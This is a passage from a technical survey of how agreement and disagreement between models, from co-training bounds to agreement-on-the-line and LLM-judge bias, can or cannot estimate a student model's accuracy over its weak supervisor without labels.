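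Goel and colleagues paired four supervisors of roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained each of the 12 pairs on 15 of the language tasks from the OpenAI experiment, using the confidence loss. The correlation between CAPA before training and the student's improvement was −0.85, so students improved more when they had been less like their supervisors. After controlling for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student, the correlation was −0.35, which is still statistically significant but accounts for only about 12% of the remaining variation.

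### Two meanings of gain

The drop from −0.85 to −0.35 may come from how Goel and colleagues measure improvement. They compare the trained student's accuracy with its accuracy before training, not with the supervisor's accuracy. On average, the student started at 75.1%, the supervisor scored 79.2% and the trained student reached 82.5%. The student therefore improved by 7.4 points on their measure but beat the supervisor by only 3.3 points. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have improved by 4.1 points without any gain over the supervisor.

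Copying alone can produce the negative correlation between similarity and improvement, even though a student that only copies never corrects its supervisor's errors. For example, a supervisor might be 80% accurate on two tasks. On the first, the student starts by guessing at random, so its CAPA is about 0, and copying the supervisor raises its accuracy by 30 points. On the second, the student also starts at 80% and disagrees with the supervisor on 16% of items, which gives a CAPA of 0.5, and copying doesn't improve its accuracy.

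The timing of the measurement also matters. A large disagreement before training gives the student an opportunity to learn, and training reduces it as the student moves toward the supervisor's answers. Burns and colleagues measured the disagreement that remains after training. If that is large, the student may have rejected the supervisor's errors, or it may have failed to learn.

For choosing a supervisor, the student's starting accuracy is a better baseline than the supervisor's accuracy. A given student starts at the same accuracy under every supervisor, so the supervisor that produces the largest improvement also produces the most accurate student. The supervisor with the largest student gain over its own accuracy may not produce the most accurate student, because a bad supervisor is easier to beat.

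But the correlation mostly reflects differences between tasks. Goel and colleagues note that similarity depends mainly on the task and varies little among model pairs within a task. A developer, however, has one task and several supervisors to choose from. Suppose two supervisors have CAPAs of 0.20 and 0.22 on a hard task and improve the student by 12 and 13 points, respectively. On an easy task, they have CAPAs of 0.60 and 0.62 and improve the student by 2 and 3 points. The overall correlation is strongly negative, even though the more similar supervisor improves the student more on both tasks.

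Goel and colleagues also tried three more supervisors but removed them because they made students worse on some tasks, where the supervisor was less accurate than the student initially was. These cases are some of the most informative, because a rule for choosing supervisors has to recognize the ones that would make students worse. Li and Cai cite the study as evidence that accuracy alone does not determine a supervisor's value, which is a more modest claim than that similarity can rank supervisors.

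### What the student takes from each model

A student might improve because training brings out knowledge it already has, or because it learns something only the supervisor knew. To separate these explanations, Goel and colleagues trained a second copy of each student on correct labels, then sorted the test items by whether that copy was right and whether the supervisor was right. The shares below follow from the average accuracies they report.

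| Supervisor | Copy trained on correct labels | Share of items | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 76% | 97% |
| Wrong | Right | 10% | 72% |
| Right | Wrong | 3% | 42% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 11% | 12% |

The 72% reflects knowledge that the student already had, since the supervisor was wrong on those items. The 42% suggests that the student also learned from the supervisor, because its copy got those items wrong. Some of this is chance, since training on a different random half of the data changes about a tenth of a model's predictions. That could account for most of the 12% in the last row.

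As a rough estimate from the table, the student is right and the supervisor wrong on about 8.5% of items, and the reverse holds on about 3.8%, so the disagreement rate is about 12% and the correction share about 0.7. Because this estimate multiplies averages from different tasks, it is somewhat too favorable, implying a gain of 4.7 points instead of 3.3. Even so, most disagreements appear to have been improvements. However, the disagreement rate is hardly larger than the share of predictions that change when a model trains on different data.

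If a student correctly answered every item that either its supervisor or its correctly trained copy got right, it would score 89.2%, compared with 86.3% for the copy alone. A PGR of 1 is therefore not necessarily the limit, but to exceed it, the student would have to accept the supervisor's answer on some disputed items and reject it on others.

### Models that share errors

Goel and colleagues found that language-model judges favor models similar to themselves. This could bias estimates of the correction share that rely on another model, rather than human labels, to decide who is right on the disputed items. They had nine models grade the free-form answers of dozens of others without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, although the Llama model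 was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for the graded model's accuracy.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found a related problem when they used one model's answers as the answer key for judging other models. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers correct when they matched its own. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. This is a problem for weak-to-strong training, where a successful student is more accurate than its supervisor. If the supervisor is the judge, the student's score is its rate of agreement with the supervisor, so correcting any of the supervisor's errors counts as a mistake.

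Using a more capable judge from another company may not solve this. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that CAPA between models from different developers rose with the models' accuracy. Kim and colleagues found the same among 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. On the smaller leaderboard, when two models were both wrong on a four-option question, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but accurate models shared many even when their developers and designs differed.

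More recent models show the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but counting votes did not always identify the correct answer.

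## Co-training and the case that agreement is evidence of accuracy

Two models with unrelated errors will rarely be wrong on the same items, so if they agree often, both are probably accurate. This doesn't hold for models that share errors, because they can agree without being right. The argument comes from research on co-training, which began 25 years before the OpenAI experiment. It can reverse the ranking that the misfit theorem suggests, because it implies that among students of one supervisor, the student that disagrees least with the supervisor should be the best.

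### Two views of the same example

*Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) studies how to train classifiers with very few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones. One task was to find the home pages of university courses. A program can recognize such a page from the words on it, or from the words in the links that point to it. Blum and Mitchell call these two sources of information *views*, and assume that either view alone would be enough to classify every page correctly, given enough labeled data.

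Co-training trains one classifier on each view, starting with the same few labeled pages. Each classifier then labels the unlabeled pages it is most confident about, and both train again with those pages added to the training set. For example, if a link reads "my advisor", the page it points to probably belongs to a professor. Once the link classifier has labeled that page, the other classifier can use it to learn which words appear on professors' pages.

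Blum and Mitchell tested this on 1,051 pages from four computer science departments. Of these, 22% were course home pages, so always answering "no" would give an error rate of 22%. They started with 12 labeled pages, ran 30 rounds and averaged the results over five random splits of the data. Co-training lowered the page classifier's error from 12.9% to 6.2%, and the error of the two classifiers combined from 11.1% to 5.0%. The link classifier's error fell only from 12.4% to 11.6%.

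Their explanation assumes *conditional independence*, meaning that among pages with the same correct answer, the words on a page are unrelated to the words in its links. Nothing on the page then predicts where the link classifier will go wrong, so its mistakes act as random noise in the page classifier's training labels. Blum and Mitchell prove that under this assumption, a link classifier slightly better than chance can train the page classifier to any desired accuracy without further labels, provided the page classifier can learn from randomly mislabeled examples. Burns and colleagues later found that students remove random noise from their labels much more easily than systematic errors.

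Blum and Mitchell found this result almost too strong and took it as a reason to doubt the independence assumption. The assumption is somewhat plausible, because the links to a page usually come from people other than its author. But if it held exactly, unlabeled pages alone would narrow the possible rules to four: the correct rule, its reverse, always "yes" and always "no".

### How disagreement limits error

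Suppose two classifiers answer yes-or-no questions with error rates e₁ and e₂, both below one half, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so

D = e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁) = e₁ + e₂ − 2e₁e₂

Subtracting e₁ from D leaves e₂(1 − 2e₁), which cannot be negative when e₁ is below one half. The same holds with the classifiers swapped, so D is at least as large as either error rate. If the classifiers disagree on 5% of items, both are at least 95% accurate. Without independence, a low disagreement rate could equally mean that the two classifiers make the same mistakes.

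If classifier 1 is the supervisor and classifier 2 the student, the formula becomes

student error = (D − e₁) / (1 − 2e₁)

If a supervisor's error rate e₁ is 30%, a disagreement rate D of 42% means that the student is no better than the supervisor. At 38% the student's error rate is 20%, and at 30% it is zero. A developer who doesn't know e₁ can still use D to rank the supervisor's students, because e₁ is the same for all of them and a student's error rate rises with D.

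Comparing students of different supervisors is harder. A supervisor with 25% error and a perfect student disagree on 25% of items, while a supervisor and student that each have 10% error disagree on 18%. Choosing the pair with less disagreement would select the worse student, though under the bound its error is still at most 18%.

Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001), in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, prove a more general bound. It allows any number of classes, classifiers that sometimes decline to answer, and a limited number of unlabeled examples. Take the items that classifier 2 assigns to some class, and let d be the share of them on which classifier 1 gives a different answer. With unlimited data and no abstentions, their bound becomes

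error of classifier 1 on that class ≤ d / (1 − 2d)

as long as d is below one half for every class. If d is 10%, the error is at most 12.5%. A limited sample makes the bound looser, especially for complicated classifiers, but more unlabeled data tightens it again.

To see why the bound holds, let p be the share of these items that belong to the class. Conditional independence implies that classifier 1 makes mistakes on them at its usual rate for the class, whatever classifier 2 answered. Those mistakes are all disagreements, so d is at least p times the error rate. Dasgupta and colleagues show that p is at least 1 − 2d, because the classifiers could not agree so often if many of the items belonged to other classes. The error rate is therefore at most d/(1 − 2d). In terms of information theory, any information that the two classifiers' answers share must be information about the correct answer.

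Agreement can't distinguish a pair of correct classifiers from a pair that gets every answer backwards. Dasgupta and colleagues propose using a few labeled examples to rule out the backwards pair. Two classifiers that always answer "yes" also agree perfectly, and if 80% of the correct answers are "yes", each has an error rate of 20%. The theorem requires agreement on every class, so it excludes this pair, which never answers "no". The simple formula doesn't apply to them either, because they are wrong on the same items.

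Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge that conditional independence is "at best only approximately true in practice".

### Recovering the errors of three classifiers

With three classifiers, the disagreement rates are enough to calculate every error rate exactly, again assuming independent errors. Multiplying the formula for D by two and subtracting it from one gives a product:

1 − 2D₁₂ = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)

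Each factor is a classifier's accuracy minus its error rate, which is zero for random guessing and one for a perfect classifier. Three classifiers form three pairs, so there are three equations for the three unknown errors. Multiplying the equations for the two pairs that include classifier 1 and dividing by the third leaves

(1 − 2e₁)² = (1 − 2D₁₂)(1 − 2D₁₃) / (1 − 2D₂₃)

Error rates of 10%, 20% and 30% produce disagreement rates of 26%, 34% and 38%. Someone who knows only the disagreement rates can calculate 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. The square root is 0.8, so e₁ is 10%. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives 0.6 and 0.4, which correspond to errors of 20% and 30%. The square root could also be −0.8, which would mean all three classifiers are worse than chance, so the method has to assume they are not.

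The calculation is sensitive to sampling error when classifiers are weak. When three classifiers each have a 40% error rate, each pair disagrees on 48% of items. If sampling error raises the measured disagreement between classifiers 2 and 3 to 49%, the estimated error of classifier 1 falls from 40% to 36%.

Several later methods build on the same idea. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, 2014) extends the calculation to classifiers with related errors by finding the solution in which the errors are least dependent. *Ranking and Combining Multiple Predictors without Labeled Data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2014) ranks many classifiers at once by the average of each classifier's accuracies on the two classes. *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) uses three conditionally independent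 views to estimate a model's loss on new kinds of data.

### Why a trained student breaks the assumption

A student learns from its supervisor's answers, mistakes included, so their errors are usually related. Suppose a supervisor has an error rate of 30%. Its student copies every answer except for a random 5%, which it flips. A third model, trained separately, has 20% error and makes its mistakes independently of the other two. The supervisor and student disagree on 5% of items, the supervisor and the third model on 38%, and the student and the third model on 39.2%. The three-classifier calculation gives

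| Model | True error | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 30% | 0% |
| Student | 32% | 5% |
| Independent model | 20% | 38% |

The method ranks the most accurate model last and estimates the supervisor's error as zero. It works by finding a hidden set of answers that explains all the agreement among the models and treating those answers as the truth, and here the supervisor's own answers explain the agreement completely. A perfect supervisor, a student with 5% error and an independent model with 38% error would have exactly the same disagreement rates as the actual models, so no amount of unlabeled data can reveal the mistake.

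Adding a fourth model may not help. Four models have six disagreement rates but only four unknown error rates, so the equations can be inconsistent, which shows that the errors are related. But if the fourth model is another student that copies the supervisor's labels and flips some at random, independently of the first student, all six equations are consistent and the supervisor again appears perfect. Li and Cai prove a similar limit for numerical labels, where disagreements among supervisors show how their errors differ but not the error they all share.

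In Burns and colleagues' experiments, the student's agreement with the supervisor often exceeded the supervisor's accuracy. This is direct evidence against independent errors, because with independent errors and a supervisor better than chance, the disagreement rate could not fall below the supervisor's error rate.

One comparison still works when student and supervisor share errors. Suppose a third model has error e₃, below one half, and its errors are independent of the student's and of the supervisor's. Its disagreement with either of them is

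e₃ + (1 − 2e₃) × that model's error

so the one that disagrees less with the third model is more accurate. In the example, the third model disagrees with the student slightly more than with the supervisor, and the student is indeed slightly worse. The difference is smaller than the true gap in accuracy, 1.2 points instead of 2, so a developer needs a large sample to detect it.

The same comparison could rank checkpoints without labels, but it requires a model whose errors are unrelated to the supervisor's. Training that model on different labels is not enough. Goel and colleagues, among others, have found that accurate language models from different companies often choose the same wrong answers.

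### Replacing independence with expansion

Co-training can work without independence. Balcan, Blum and Yang (2004), in *Co-Training and Expansion*, consider the positive examples, such as the course home pages. Each classifier is confident about some of them. Their condition, called *expansion*, is

share on which exactly one is confident ≥ ε × the smaller of (share on which both are confident, share on which neither is)

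for some fixed ε above zero. As long as both shares on the right are positive, there are examples on which one classifier can teach the other.

Suppose the pages and the links each fall into clusters by wording, and the pages in each cluster occur with links from only three clusters. The views are then far from independent, because the words on a page rule out most kinds of links. But labels can still spread from cluster to cluster over many rounds if the clusters are well connected.

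The proof by Balcan and colleagues requires classifiers that are never confident and wrong. In a rough analysis, they also find that when some examples connect positive clusters to negative ones, wrong labels accumulate slowly at first, but much faster once the classifiers have covered most of the positive examples.

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) adapts expansion to a student trained by one supervisor. It replaces the two views with *neighbors*, inputs that should have the same answer, such as a movie review and its paraphrases. A student is robust on an item if it gives the same answer to the item and its neighbors. If a student is robust on a correctly labeled review and answers it correctly, it also answers the paraphrases correctly, including any that the supervisor labeled wrongly.

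The bound covers the items of one class that the supervisor labeled. Let α be the supervisor's error rate on them, D the share on which student and supervisor differ, and r the share on which the student is not robust. The expansion constant c measures how far correct answers spread. If c is 0.8 and the student is right and robust on half of the correctly labeled items, those items have neighbors among at least 40% of the mislabeled ones. When c is large enough and the student fits the labels well enough,

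student error ≤ D + α(1 − 3c/2) + r × 2α/(1 − 2α)

With no expansion, c is zero and the bound is never better than D + α, a bound that holds for any two classifiers. But if α is 20%, c is 0.8, D is 15% and the student is robust everywhere, its error is at most 11%. Lang and colleagues also prove a version for students that give most items the same answer as most of their neighbors, a more realistic requirement.

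In this bound, more disagreement makes the guarantee weaker. The misfit theorem instead subtracts disagreement from the supervisor's error, although Charikar and colleagues describe it as closely related to the disagreement bounds from co-training. The two results are compatible because they treat disagreement differently. In the misfit theorem, the student is already as close to the supervisor as it can get, and the remaining disagreement consists of supervisor errors it cannot represent. Lang and colleagues use c to account for supervisor errors that a robust student cannot easily copy, and add D in full because some of it may be new mistakes by the student. A developer comparing two equally robust students of one supervisor would prefer the one with more disagreement under the misfit theorem, and the one with less under the expansion bound if c is the same for both.

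Lang and colleagues tested their theory on IMDb movie reviews. The supervisor was a crude rule that labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if it appeared less often, and gave no label if the counts were equal. The student was a linear classifier on the internal features of SentenceBERT, a pretrained language model. The bounds below come from a slightly tighter version of the formula, and the student's errors are the worst of five training runs.

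| Reviews | Expansion c | Supervisor error | Disagreement | Bound on student error | Student error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 12% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 29% | 37% | 35% |

The bound correctly indicated that the student would improve over the rule on negative reviews. It did not guarantee improvement on positive reviews, where the student did slightly worse than the rule. Disagreement was more than twice as high on positive reviews as on negative ones. The correction share estimated from these figures was about 0.8 on negative reviews and just under one half on positive ones. On reviews with no label, the student's error was 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, both better than chance.

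A different student, such as a classifier that counts words, could have reproduced the rule perfectly by giving all its weight to "incredible" and "horrible". It would then never disagree with the rule, so it could not improve on it. In co-training, the student would not see the words that the supervisor used.

Measuring expansion requires correct labels, because it depends on which of the supervisor's labels are wrong. Lang and colleagues estimated c from labeled reviews, using paraphrases written by language models as neighbors. Even with labels, finding the exact value is computationally intractable, so they trained many students on different samples and took the lowest value they found. They did this to test the theory, not to choose models. Without labels, a developer can measure D and check how often the student's answer changes when the input is paraphrased, but can't determine α or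 c.

### When disagreement has to start high

The theory of co-training also explains why some disagreement is necessary. Two classifiers that agree on everything have nothing to teach each other. Wang and Zhou (2017), in *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms*, show that the classifiers don't need separate views, and can instead be two different learning algorithms trained on the same data. For their guarantee of improvement to apply from the first round, the initial disagreement must satisfy

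D > e₁ + e₂/2 and D > e₂ + e₁/2

If both classifiers have error rates of 20%, they must disagree on more than 30% of items. Independent errors would produce 32% disagreement, which is just enough. At error rates of 30%, they must disagree on more than 45% of items, but independent errors would produce only 42%.

As the classifiers train on each other's labels, their disagreement tends to fall. Wang and Zhou prove that disagreement and error rates both eventually level off, and in their experiments the two usually fell or leveled off together. But in one experiment on the course pages, disagreement rose for several rounds before it fell. Wang and Zhou attribute the rise to the small initial training set of 12 pages. The first classifiers had learned little, and each then learned more about the task from its own view. Choosing the round with the least disagreement could therefore be a mistake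 early in training.

A developer can measure the initial disagreement without labels, but the threshold depends on the error rates. Two classifiers that disagree on 20% of items meet the condition if each has a 10% error rate but fail it if each has a 20% error rate. Both cases are possible when errors are not independent.

Wang and Zhou also give a necessary and sufficient condition for co-training to label every item correctly. They represent each view as a graph that connects items likely to have the same answer, and labels spread along the connections. Every unlabeled item must have a path to a labeled one through the two graphs combined, and the correct labels that reach it must outweigh the wrong ones. A developer can check for the paths using only the graphs and the initial labels, but needs correct answers to tell whether the labels reaching each item are right.

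## Estimating a network's accuracy from its agreement with other networks

Neural networks trained on the same data tend to share errors, so the co-training bounds do not apply to them. But in many experiments, agreement between such networks has predicted their accuracy to within a few percentage points. Those networks learned from correct labels, while a student learns from its supervisor's labels, so the same methods may not work for comparing a student with its supervisor.

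### Two runs of the same training procedure

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of image classifiers with the same architecture and settings. When each network in a pair was wrong on a share *e* of the test images, the two disagreed on about *e* of the images, though they could have disagreed on anywhere from none to 2*e*. Nakkiran and Bansal had reported this in 2020 for networks trained on separate datasets. Jiang and colleagues found that it nearly holds even when both networks are trained on the same dataset, where one would expect them to make mostly the same mistakes.

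The figures below are averages over 100 networks, each trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories.

| What differed between the runs | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training images | 33.5% | 30.2% |

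Disagreement also helped to rank networks that differed in width, depth and batch size. Across all settings, R², the share of variation in accuracy that a straight-line fit to disagreement accounts for, was generally above 0.85. Part of this strong fit came from the large difference between networks trained with and without data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. Within each group, R² was about 0.7 and Kendall's rank correlation was about 0.6, so disagreement put roughly one in five pairs of networks in the wrong order.

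### The calibration condition

Jiang and colleagues explain the result by *calibration*, a property of the whole set of networks that a training procedure could produce with different random choices. For some yes-or-no questions, a share p of these networks answer "yes". The networks are calibrated if "yes" is the correct answer to a share p of those questions, for every p.

Two networks picked at random disagree on such a question when one answers "yes" and the other "no", which has probability 2p(1 − p). A single network is wrong if it answers "no" when the answer is "yes", or the reverse:

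error = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

Error and disagreement are therefore equal for every value of p, and so equal overall. The second network's answers can stand in for the correct ones because both contain the same share of "yes" within each group of questions.

The equality fails when the networks are overconfident. If 80% of them answer "yes" to each question in a group, but "yes" is correct for only 60% of the questions, then on average two networks disagree 32% of the time and a single network is wrong 44% of the time.

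Jiang and colleagues extend the proof to any number of answers and show that the gap between average error and average disagreement is at most the calibration error. In the runs above, this limit was between 4 and 10 points, and the actual gap was between 1 and 3. The proof covers averages over many pairs of networks, so it does not explain why the gap was so small for a single pair.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. The average disagreement rate is the error rate one would predict from the networks' votes, so it equals the true error only if those votes are accurate on average. Checking this requires correct labels for the test data, and anyone who has them can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to the final version of their paper after reading a preprint of the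 critique.

Kirsch and Gal also trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and measured their calibration while adding images on which the networks disagreed more. Calibration worsened as disagreement increased, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10, which includes images from another source. The guarantee is therefore weakest where networks disagree most, which is where a developer would most want to estimate the error.

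In the same experiment, however, the actual gap between error and disagreement leveled off, and error rose almost linearly with disagreement. A constant gap would not affect a ranking. But Kirsch and Gal varied the images and kept the networks the same, so their result does not show that the gap is constant across the candidates a developer is choosing among.

### Agreement on familiar and shifted data

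A model often has to work on *shifted* data, meaning data that differ from its training data, such as scans from a new hospital. Jiang and colleagues found that disagreement sometimes matched error on shifted data too. They trained networks on one style of picture and tested them on others. Disagreement approximately matched error for pretrained networks, except when they were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

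Miller and colleagues showed that, across many networks, accuracy on shifted data is often almost a linear function of accuracy on familiar data. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) plotted agreement in the same way, with one point for each pair of networks. When the accuracies fell on a line, the agreements fell on nearly the same line, and when the accuracies were scattered, so were the agreements. This pattern, which they call *agreement-on-the-line*, does not require disagreement to equal error.

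The lines are straightest on a *probit* scale, which converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1, 97.7% becomes 2 and 99.9% becomes 3, so a rise from 97.7% to 99.9% counts as much as one from 50% to 84%. Writing z for the probit value, the finding is that

z(shifted accuracy) ≈ slope × z(familiar accuracy) + intercept

z(shifted agreement) ≈ slope × z(familiar agreement) + intercept

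with about the same slope and intercept in both. The lower line requires no correct labels. Other kinds of classifier, such as random forests, often had straight lines as well, but their agreement line did not match their accuracy line.

### Reading accuracy off the line

The simpler of two estimators, ALine-S, measures how often each pair of networks agrees on familiar data and on shifted data, and fits a line relating the two rates. It then applies that line to each network's accuracy on labeled familiar data to estimate its accuracy on the shifted data.

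CIFAR-10.1 is a later attempt to re-create the CIFAR-10 test set. Its agreement line had a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. An accuracy of 90% on CIFAR-10 has a probit value of 1.28, so the estimated probit value on CIFAR-10.1 is 0.857 × 1.28 − 0.205 = 0.89, which converts to an accuracy of 81.4%. The true accuracy line gives 80.6%.

If the slope is positive, ALine-S ranks networks in the same order as their accuracy on familiar data. It estimates how far accuracy falls on the new data, but for choosing a network it only helps to confirm that accuracy on familiar data is a sensible guide.

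The other estimator, ALine-D, also uses how often each particular pair agrees on the shifted data. Averaging the accuracy equation over two networks, and using their own agreement to eliminate the intercept, gives

average z(shifted accuracy) = z(shifted agreement) + slope × [average z(familiar accuracy) − z(familiar agreement)]

A developer can measure or estimate every term on the right side of the equation. With n networks, the method has n(n − 1)/2 such equations and n unknown accuracies, so three networks are enough for a solution. With more than three, it finds the accuracies that best fit all the equations together. A network that agrees unusually little with the others on shifted data gets a lower estimate, so ALine-D can change how the networks rank.

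The table gives R² for both lines and each method's average error in percentage points. The last column shows the error from using agreement itself as the estimate of accuracy.

| Shifted data | R², accuracy | R², agreement | ALine-S | ALine-D | Agreement alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 6.7 |
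| fMoW (satellite images) | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 9.0 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 0.74 | 0.42 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue samples) | 0.26 | 0.23 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 6.8 |

Baek and colleagues report an error of at most 2% where the line holds, but on CIFAR-10.2 it was nearly twice that. Among the shifts with strong lines, this was the only one where the lines' slopes differed by more than chance would explain. On Camelyon17, networks with the same accuracy on familiar data differed widely in accuracy on tissue from new hospitals, so there was no line to base an estimate on.

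The method also works on checkpoints from a single training run, though less precisely. ALine-D's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2. Errors of that size could easily put the checkpoints of a typical run in the wrong order.

### When the label-free check misleads

A developer can test for the line without labels from the shifted data by checking whether the agreements fall on a line. This check would have warned of the failures on Camelyon17 and iWildCam.

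But agreement depends only on the networks' answers. If someone changed the correct answers to a tenth of the shifted items without changing the inputs, every network's accuracy could change by up to ten points, but the agreement line would not change. The check therefore relies on a pattern seen in past datasets, and a dataset can pass it even if all the networks make the same new mistake.

*Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (Lee, Moniri and colleagues, 2023) is a theoretical analysis of simplified networks in which only the last layer learns. Whether their disagreement falls on a line depends on the size of the networks and on whether they share starting weights or training data. When it does, the line has the same slope as the line for error but can have a different intercept. If the intercepts differ, every accuracy estimate will be off even though disagreement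 passes the check of falling on a line.

The agreement line can also have a different slope from the accuracy line, as *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) shows for fine-tuned models. It compares three ways of producing different models from one pretrained model: starting the new output layer from random weights, shuffling the training data, and training on different random subsets of the data. All three produced strong linear trends for image classifiers built on CLIP, a pretrained vision model, but only random output layers made the agreement line match the accuracy line.

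Models trained with shuffled data or on different subsets agreed almost as often on shifted data as on familiar data, so the accuracy estimated from the line hardly fell. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, ALine-D's estimates missed by 15% of the true accuracy with random output layers, 37% with shuffled data and 36% with different subsets. The differences were smaller for language models answering questions about Amazon reviews, with errors of 6%, 10% and 16% respectively. Checking only whether the line was straight would not have revealed the problem.

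The likely reason is that light fine-tuning leaves models close to the pretrained model they came from, so on unfamiliar inputs they fall back on the same behavior. Networks trained from scratch drift further apart, whatever the source of randomness. Two studies from 2026 found similar limits in closely related models:

- *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) examines groups of networks that predict a block's movement from the same fixed features. Unfamiliar actions made their errors 2.6 times as large after ten steps, but their disagreement only 1.2 times as large.
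- *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) compares copies of a small language model stored at different numerical precision. Their disagreement was almost no better at detecting wrong answers than the uncertainty of one copy. The two signals scored 0.684 and 0.682 on AUROC, a scale on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Combining different pretrained models can provide the missing variety. When the 2024 study pooled fine-tuned GPT, OPT and Llama models, ALine-D's error was between 2% and 6% on four sets of shifted reading questions. The error was higher for the study's image classifiers, which were all built on CLIP, at 13% to 18% on pictures of household and office objects in new styles. These results exclude shifts where the agreement line had an R² of 0.95 or less. The method was unreliable for pretrained models used without fine-tuning.

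### Wider tests of agreement

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how well ten label-free methods rank models, using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. It compared each method's ranking with the true one by rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are the same and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

The method based on agreement-on-the-line had a correlation above 0.7 on 20 of the 29 datasets, more than any other method. Its correlation was 0.99 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and 0.996 on ImageNetV2, but −0.64 on Camelyon17 and −0.53 on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays. On those last two datasets, a developer who trusted the ranking would probably have done worse than by picking at random.

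Most methods estimated accuracy poorly when the models had learned a misleading clue. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, most blond people in the training data are women, so models learn to associate blond hair with women and confidently misjudge blond men. The correlation between agreement and accuracy was only 0.16 in this case, but it was between 0.68 and 0.92 when Yu and colleagues tested subgroups without a strong misleading clue.

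Results for language models are similarly mixed. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), three models inferred people's ethnicity from their names. Across eight settings, agreement among the models had a rank correlation of 0.98 with their accuracy. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) used patterns of agreement to weight the votes of nine small language models. On 1,560 questions, the weighted votes were about as accurate as they were with weights fitted to correct labels.

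*Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) reports an even closer match for models reading eye charts. Across eight combinations of model and reasoning mode, agreement with the most common answer had a correlation of 0.998 with accuracy. These combinations were easy to rank because their accuracy ranged from about 43% to 97%. One chart also showed that the match can arise for the wrong reason, because all its symbols pointed right and the models shared a tendency to answer "right".

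Shared tendencies made agreement misleading in *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), where three language models classified the mistakes that schoolchildren made in mathematics tutoring. On Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the consensus of human experts. They also agreed with each other more than the two human raters had before discussing their differences. Someone without the human labels could have taken the models' high agreement for a sign of quality.

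### Searching for the worst disagreement

Instead of relying on networks that happen to disagree, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, train one to do so. This *critic* learns to agree with a given network on familiar data while disagreeing with it as much as possible on shifted data. Its success is the *disagreement discrepancy*:

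discrepancy = disagreement on shifted data − disagreement on familiar data

If the critic's answers happened to be the correct ones, its disagreement with the network would be the network's error. It follows that

shifted error = familiar error + discrepancy between the network and the correct answers

The last term is unknown. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large, because the critic looks for disagreement and the correct answers do not. With n_f familiar and n_s shifted examples, it then holds with probability at least 1 − δ that

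shifted error ≤ familiar error + critic's discrepancy + √[(n_f + 4n_s) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_f n_s)]

The square root allows for sampling error. For δ = 1%, it adds 3.4 percentage points with 10,000 examples of each kind and 10.7 with 1,000.

The critic is a linear classifier that uses the network's own features or outputs. It looks for a simple rule that fits the familiar data but, if correct, would mean the network has a high error on the shifted data. If no such rule exists, the network's error can be high only if the correct answers follow a more complicated rule, which Rosenfeld and Garg consider less likely. They acknowledge that, apart from sampling error, their assumption is equivalent to the bound itself. A developer therefore cannot confirm the assumption for a new dataset without labels.

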